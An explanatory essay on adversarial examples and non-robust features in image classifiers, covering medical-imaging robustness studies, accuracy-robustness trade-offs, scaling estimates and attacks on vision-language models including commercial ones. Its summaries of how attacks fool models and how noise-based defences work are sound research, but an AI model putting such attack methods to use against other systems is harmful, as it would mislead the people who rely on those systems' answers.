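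This comparison depends on the change being tiny, which it is by human standards. A bird might respond very differently to two feathers that look identical to us, and we would not conclude that it had failed to recognise feathers. The size of a change to a picture depends on how it is measured, so an adversarial change that looks small to humans cannot by itself show that a network lacks concepts.

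Boge and Buckner also differ over how much understanding matters. Boge and de Regt adopt de Regt's view that scientists understand a phenomenon only if they can explain it with an *intelligible* theory. One sign of an intelligible theory is that scientists can see roughly what follows from it without exact calculation. A network that only predicts does not provide such a theory. Buckner responds to this kind of worry by arguing that ease of understanding is only one virtue of an explanation. Others are precision, accuracy and fit with existing theory, and science might trade some of one for more of another.

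A case from particle physics shows what can go wrong when nobody knows which feature a network relies on. Physicists wanted to detect unfamiliar particles without a prior theory of them. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct pictures of ordinary *jets*, sprays of particles from a collision, and treated any picture it reconstructed badly as an anomaly. They tested the network with jets from top quarks as the anomalies, and it detected them well.

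In 2021 Thorben Finke and colleagues swapped the roles, training the network on top-quark jets and treating ordinary jets as anomalies. It now did worse than picking jets at random. Top-quark jets have a more complex structure, and the network had probably only learned to reconstruct simple pictures better than complex ones. That had helped it detect anomalies in the first test because the anomalies happened to be the complex jets. Other physicists later found that the best setup for such a detector depends on the kind of anomaly, and concluded that it is hard to design one without some theory of what it should find.

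## When can a classifier that uses non-robust features be trusted?

The physicists' jet detector passed its first test because of a feature nobody had identified, and probably failed the second because of the same feature. Anyone who uses a classifier runs a similar risk. A hospital might use a network that classifies scans very accurately, partly because of patterns no radiologist can see.

The hospital could have three grounds for trusting this network. The network may be accurate on new scans from the same machines and the same kinds of patient as its training scans. It may stay accurate when conditions change, for instance when the hospital buys a new scanner. Or it may come with reasons for its answers that a doctor can check. Doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on the others.

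### Five collections of medical images

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues measured accuracy on both familiar and altered medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. They used five collections of small pictures: PathMNIST (tissue under a microscope), OctMNIST (scans of the retina), PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays), OrganSMNIST (CT slices) and BreastMNIST (ultrasound). For each collection they trained three networks of the same design:

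- a standard network, which could use any feature
- a robust network, which they trained adversarially with a limit of 4/255 in the max norm
- a network that learned only from relabelled adversarial examples with random targets, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues

They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracies for each class, so a network cannot score well just by always predicting the most common class.

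The networks trained on relabelled examples did far better than guessing on all five datasets. Their accuracy was 59.24% on PathMNIST, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on PneumoniaMNIST, compared with 50%. Medical images therefore seem to contain useful, non-robust features too, although some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the examples, which can happen when targets are random.

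The researchers then tested the networks on corrupted versions of the test pictures, with added noise, blur, altered contrast, file compression and other changes, and separately under AutoAttack. These are the results for two of the collections:

| Collection and training | Ordinary | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, standard | 88.55% | 24.89% | 0% |
| PathMNIST, adversarial | 76.08% | 45.78% | 57.45% |
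| OctMNIST, standard | 82.90% | 27.72% | 0% |
| OctMNIST, adversarial | 72.60% | 60.90% | 59.00% |

Random guessing among OctMNIST's four classes would be right 25% of the time, and the standard network did little better on the corrupted pictures. Across the five collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 to 12 percentage points. In most of the collections, it raised accuracy on corrupted pictures by 8 to 33 points.

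Mouton and colleagues attribute the standard networks' loss of accuracy under corruption to their reliance on non-robust features. They note in support that the networks trained on relabelled examples generally lost accuracy in the same way. But adversarial training also makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, which would help it tolerate noise and blur regardless of which features it used before. The researchers accept that training the standard networks on noisy or blurred pictures might narrow the gap, but they did not try it.

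PneumoniaMNIST was an exception, where the robust network was not the best on corrupted pictures and the network trained on relabelled examples stayed quite accurate. This is possible because "non-robust" describes what happens under the worst allowed change. An attacker looks for the change that reverses a feature, while blur and noise are not chosen to reverse it. So a feature that an attacker can easily reverse may still help classify a poor-quality X-ray.

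The study has other limits. Its corruptions were artificial, and scans from a different hospital might affect the networks differently. The pictures were only 32 × 32 pixels, and all the networks used the same convolutional design. Doubling the perturbation limit to 8/255 did not change the overall pattern.

The figures allow a rough calculation of when robustness pays. If every error is equally costly, the robust network is better overall once the share of corrupted pictures exceeds

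accuracy lost on ordinary pictures / (accuracy lost on ordinary pictures + accuracy gained on corrupted pictures)

This is 12.47 / (12.47 + 20.89), or about 37%, for PathMNIST and about 24% for OctMNIST. A laboratory that damages one tissue picture in ten would do better with the standard network. Spotting and retaking the damaged pictures would be better still, because even the robust network classifies fewer than half of them correctly.

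### Must robustness cost accuracy?

The medical networks may have lost accuracy because the robust features in these pictures predict the labels less well. Current training methods may also be bad at finding the robust features, in which case better methods could prevent the loss of accuracy.

For some data, any highly accurate classifier must rely on non-robust features, however it is trained. In the artificial data that Tsipras and colleagues described in 2018, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and the other features are weak and can all be reversed by an attacker. A classifier that is 99% accurate on this data is wrong in only 1% of all cases, so it must be right in at least four fifths of the 5% where the strong feature is misleading. It can do this only by following the weak features in those cases.

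The attacker takes a case where the strong feature is right and shifts the weak features until the case looks just like one of the exceptions. The classifier again follows the weak features, which now makes it wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its accuracy under attack is at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. This limit applies to every classifier with 99% accuracy, so more training data would not help.

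On other data, accuracy and robustness don't conflict. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem for which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Adversarial training finds it, whereas standard training finds one that is accurate but fragile. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) adds another case where the two do conflict. It analyses simplified versions of the networks behind chatbots, which learn a new task from examples supplied with the question. Adversarial training can lower their ordinary accuracy even with unlimited data.

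Nobody has a proof of this kind for photographs, so the evidence comes from comparing trained networks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the ordinary accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks with that of standard networks. The robust networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking that uses AutoAttack. The second column of the table covers the 90 robust networks for which a standard network of exactly the same design had a published accuracy.

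| Dataset and limit | Average loss of ordinary accuracy | Most robust network, ordinary | Most robust network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 (ℓ2) | 4.0 points | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (max norm) | 7.9 points | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 (max norm) | 8.5 points | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 (max norm) | 14.0 points | 75.1% | 44.8% |

The published accuracies come from networks with different training recipes, and some of the robust networks had extra training data, so these losses don't isolate the effect of adversarial training. The losses have also been shrinking. The average robust ImageNet network classified 62.6% of unaltered photographs correctly in 2019 and 77.4% in 2024, the year of the newest networks in the ranking.

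#### Would larger networks be enough?

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated how far larger networks and more data could take adversarial training on CIFAR-10. They trained networks of many sizes on millions of computer-generated pictures and fitted a formula to the results. For generated pictures of perfect quality, it is

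loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains. The researchers calculated that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. Their best network reached 74%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time.

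They also showed people pictures that had fooled their best network. From this small study they estimated that people, too, would give the original label to only about 90% of attacked pictures, because the other 10% no longer fit their labels. For example, one picture of a horse no longer clearly looked like a horse.

The limit in this study was 8/255, which researchers usually treat as too small to alter what a picture shows. That assumption seems to fail for some CIFAR-10 pictures when the attack targets a robust network. A network would have to disagree with people about those pictures to score 100% on this test, so part of the gap between 75% and 100% comes from a fault in the test.

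These results bear on an older disagreement between two AI safety researchers, described in the 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky expected that networks trained by gradient descent would keep strange exceptions that no realistic amount of computing power could remove. Paul Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work, given a large enough network and enough data. On CIFAR-10, the predicted ceiling is about human performance, as Christiano's view would suggest, but the estimated computing power needed to reach it is closer to what Yudkowsky feared. The estimate is based on 2024 training methods, and better methods could lower it.

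### Attacks as one kind of distribution shift

A new scanner, a foggy day and an adversarial attack all cause *distribution shift*, meaning that the data a classifier meets in use differs from its training data. One can describe the accuracy that a user can count on as

guaranteed accuracy = min over D′ in U of accuracy on D′

where U contains all the data distributions that the classifier might meet. Adversarial training prepares a network for one particular U, which contains whatever an attacker can produce by changing each picture within the limit ε. Fog changes many pixels by far more than ε, so robustness to small perturbations promises nothing about fog.

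Some robustness researchers see adversarial examples as a special case of a familiar problem, in which classifiers rely on superficial patterns and fail when those patterns change. They want the field to study many kinds of distribution shift together instead of concentrating on tiny perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues agreed in their reply that a wider range of shifts would help identify more non-robust features.

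Training a network to handle one kind of shift can make it worse at handling another. Adversarial training makes networks more sensitive to gradual changes across a picture, such as fog, and in one test it reduced accuracy on foggy pictures from 85.7% to 55.3%. The gains on corrupted medical images are averages over many corruptions, so they are consistent with losses on some of them.

Larger networks may be more robust to everyday changes in pictures. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the error rate on altered pictures fell by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of parameters. Despite the paper's title, this average mostly covers random or natural changes, such as noise, masks and drawings of the objects, rather than worst-case attacks. However, *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), which tested models that answer questions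 about pictures, found that robustness to everyday corruption did not simply increase with the number of parameters.

Visible features can be just as unreliable under distribution shift. Freiesleben and Grote describe a network that diagnosed pneumonia partly from hooks at the edges of X-ray images. Changing each pixel by a few brightness levels would probably not hide a hook, so the hook is likely to be a robust feature in the technical sense. But it is useless in a hospital whose X-rays have no hooks. In PneumoniaMNIST, by contrast, the network trained on relabelled examples remained accurate on corrupted pictures. A hospital therefore can't infer from a feature's robustness to small perturbations whether the feature will remain useful under the changes the hospital expects.

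### Models that answer questions about pictures

Many newer systems are *vision-language models*, which take a picture and a question and answer in words rather than choosing from a fixed list of labels. A vision encoder turns the picture into numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. Many of these systems use CLIP, an encoder that learned to match pictures with captions from a very large dataset. Such broad training might make the encoder less reliant on fragile patterns.

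The evidence so far is not encouraging. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested LLaVA, an openly available vision-language model, on four sets of questions about pictures. The table shows its average accuracy, with an attack limit of 8/255:

| Vision encoder | Training of the rest of the model | Ordinary | Strongest attack |
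|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Standard | 54.5% | 0% |
| CLIP | Adversarial | 36.5% | 0% |
| Robust version of CLIP | Standard | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Robust version of CLIP | Adversarial | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Adversarial training did harm and brought no benefit when the encoder was the ordinary CLIP. If the encoder supplies mostly non-robust features, the language model has few robust ones to use.

The robust features also have to suit the task, since features that are enough to recognise a dog may not be enough to read a street sign. With an encoder that had learned robust features only from ImageNet labels, the model answered 9.8% of questions about writing in pictures correctly, compared with 42.9% for CLIP.

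Adding random noise to each picture before the model processed it made the CLIP version about as robust as the adversarially trained ones, with less computation and little loss of ordinary accuracy. The noise moved the encoder's output for an attacked picture back towards its output for the original. Malik and colleagues warn that this does not protect against an attacker who knows exactly how the defence works.

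Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP, like ordinary classifiers, accepts an enormous range of meaningless pictures. They collected pictures that CLIP matched very strongly with phrases such as "a photo of a bedroom". These varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible dimensions, and so did the pictures it matched with a string of random letters. Natural photographs of a single kind of scene varied along about 20 dimensions.

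Commercial systems are vulnerable too. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often such errors happen.

Users could cope with some errors if the model were reliably less confident when it was wrong. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) measures this with AUROC, the probability that a correct answer receives more confidence than a wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect warning gives 1. Attacks lowered AUROC by 0.44 to 0.76. The largest drop leaves it at 0.24 at most, so wrong answers usually receive more confidence than correct ones.

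The same altered pictures lowered other models' scores by at most 0.05. A second model might therefore help expose an attack on the first, unless the attacker targets both.

More computation at the time of answering can also help. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that this made models much more robust, mainly those that had already had some adversarial training. As in the LLaVA experiments, the extra computation helped when the model already had robust features.

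### Can an explanation be both faithful and understandable?

A doctor who cannot judge a network's accuracy on a particular scan may want to know why it gave its answer. But Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both faithful to the network and meaningful to people.

A *faithful* explanation reports what led to the answer, including any pattern that contributed to it but means nothing to people. Some methods make explanations easier to read by favouring smooth or familiar shapes, which on this view hides features that the network uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that researchers have to change what the network learns, by building human assumptions into its training, and cannot repair the explanation afterwards.

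An example from the medical study fits this argument. Mouton and colleagues made *saliency maps* for a CT slice showing a right kidney. These maps mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the network's score. The robust network's map concentrated on the relevant anatomy and stayed much the same when the researchers attacked the picture. The standard network's map looked almost like noise and changed markedly under attack. A doctor could make some sense of the robust network's map, although it shows only where the network is sensitive, not what it detects there.

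The argument is weakest where it moves from "fragile" to "meaningless". In the made-up example of cat and dog pictures with 10,000 grey pixels, average brightness is a non-robust feature at a limit of 8/255. Yet "cat pictures are slightly brighter on average" is a faithful explanation that anyone can understand. Real networks may also use features like this. Increasing the contrast makes visible the fine detail that helps them classify filtered photographs, and some fragile features respond to parts of familiar things. The argument therefore applies only to features that nobody can describe, and researchers may learn to describe more of them.

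Researchers can look for descriptions by tracing features inside the network. The sparse autoencoders that Gorton and Lewis used break a layer's activity into separate directions, and researchers can see which pictures activate each one. But an ordinary photograph activated 126 directions on average, many of them unnamed. A list of them would not help a doctor much, and a short summary would leave things out. Tracing is also less faithful for standard networks, which rely more on non-robust features, because the autoencoders reconstructed their activity less accurately than that of robust networks.

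Adversarial training makes explanations easier to read, but people may still not understand them, because robust networks also respond confidently to pictures in which people recognise nothing. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objects that adversarial training only treats symptoms. It makes a network rely less on certain features but does not ensure that the network learns the category people had in mind.

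As the essay explains, this matters even if nobody plans an attack. People may believe they have trained a network to recognise birds when it has learned a strange category that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out some obvious birds. Tests on ordinary photographs would not reveal the difference.

A hospital can also check how reliable a classifier is without understanding the pattern it uses. The hospital can find out on which scanners and for which patients the pattern has predicted correctly, and whether the pattern disappears when the equipment changes. This record does not explain the classifier's answer for a particular scan, but the hospital can use it to judge how far to rely on that answer.

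### Choosing for a particular setting

Freiesleben and Grote suggest asking several questions before relying on a model. Will the data it is used on resemble the training data, and will that data change over time? Might someone adapt their behaviour to mislead the model? Could the model's predictions change the situation, for example by making some patients avoid a hospital? The acceptable loss of accuracy also depends on the task. A model that supports medical decisions needs a stricter limit than one that filters emails from fraudulent publishers.

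#### Stable conditions

A laboratory that photographs every tissue sample with the same microscope and stain has little reason to give up non-robust features, since doing so could lower its accuracy by up to 12 percentage points. Mouton and colleagues also recommend keeping these features when accuracy on familiar data is the main goal.

The laboratory still needs to check from time to time that conditions are stable. Diseases can change as well as equipment. Freiesleben and Grote point out that a dry cough and a loss of smell were clear signs of COVID-19 in 2020 but had become less common by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated.

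#### Changing conditions

The best evidence that a classifier can be trusted with new cameras, lighting or patients is a test under those conditions. A network for diagnosing diabetic eye disease matched certified specialists during its development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

Adversarial training is worth trying if the expected changes resemble noise or blur. It may make performance worse if they resemble fog, and in the medical study it took about ten times as much computation as standard training. Training on pictures from several scanners, or on pictures altered to imitate the expected changes, addresses the problem more directly and lets the network keep any non-robust features that survive those changes.

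#### A deliberate attacker

An attacker chooses pictures that make the classifier fail, so its average accuracy on ordinary pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. Standard networks are unsuitable, since attacks within the usual limits can reduce their accuracy to about zero. Adversarial training helps, but not enough to rely on alone. The most robust ImageNet network in Bunzel's comparison misclassified 21% of photographs without an attack and 38% under attack. An attacker may also ignore these limits. In one experiment, a coloured patch placed in a scene disrupted how self-driving cars detect motion.

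A program that searches through millions of possibilities for the one a network rates most highly can end up with an input that exploits the network's errors, even though nobody intended an attack. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* raises this worry about AI systems that would guide a powerful search with a network trained to rate how good actions are. The network could be right about nearly all ordinary actions and still be badly wrong about the unusual ones that such a search would find.

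#### A person who must approve the decision

Human approval works well against errors that people can see. Small perturbations barely affect what people report, so a person checking a picture of a dog will notice if the network has labelled it "frog". Approval works less well where the network is most valuable, which is in detecting patterns that people miss. If a doctor sees nothing unusual on a scan but the network classifies it as showing a tumour, the doctor cannot tell by looking again whether the network detected a useful faint pattern or made a mistake.

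In such cases the hospital must choose between a more accurate network with a good record and a less accurate one whose reasons a doctor can partly check. Mouton and colleagues say it is unclear which network users would prefer, and they suggest asking clinicians in realistic settings. A hospital could also run both networks and order a further test when they disagree, since the answers for those scans are the most likely to depend on features the doctor cannot see.
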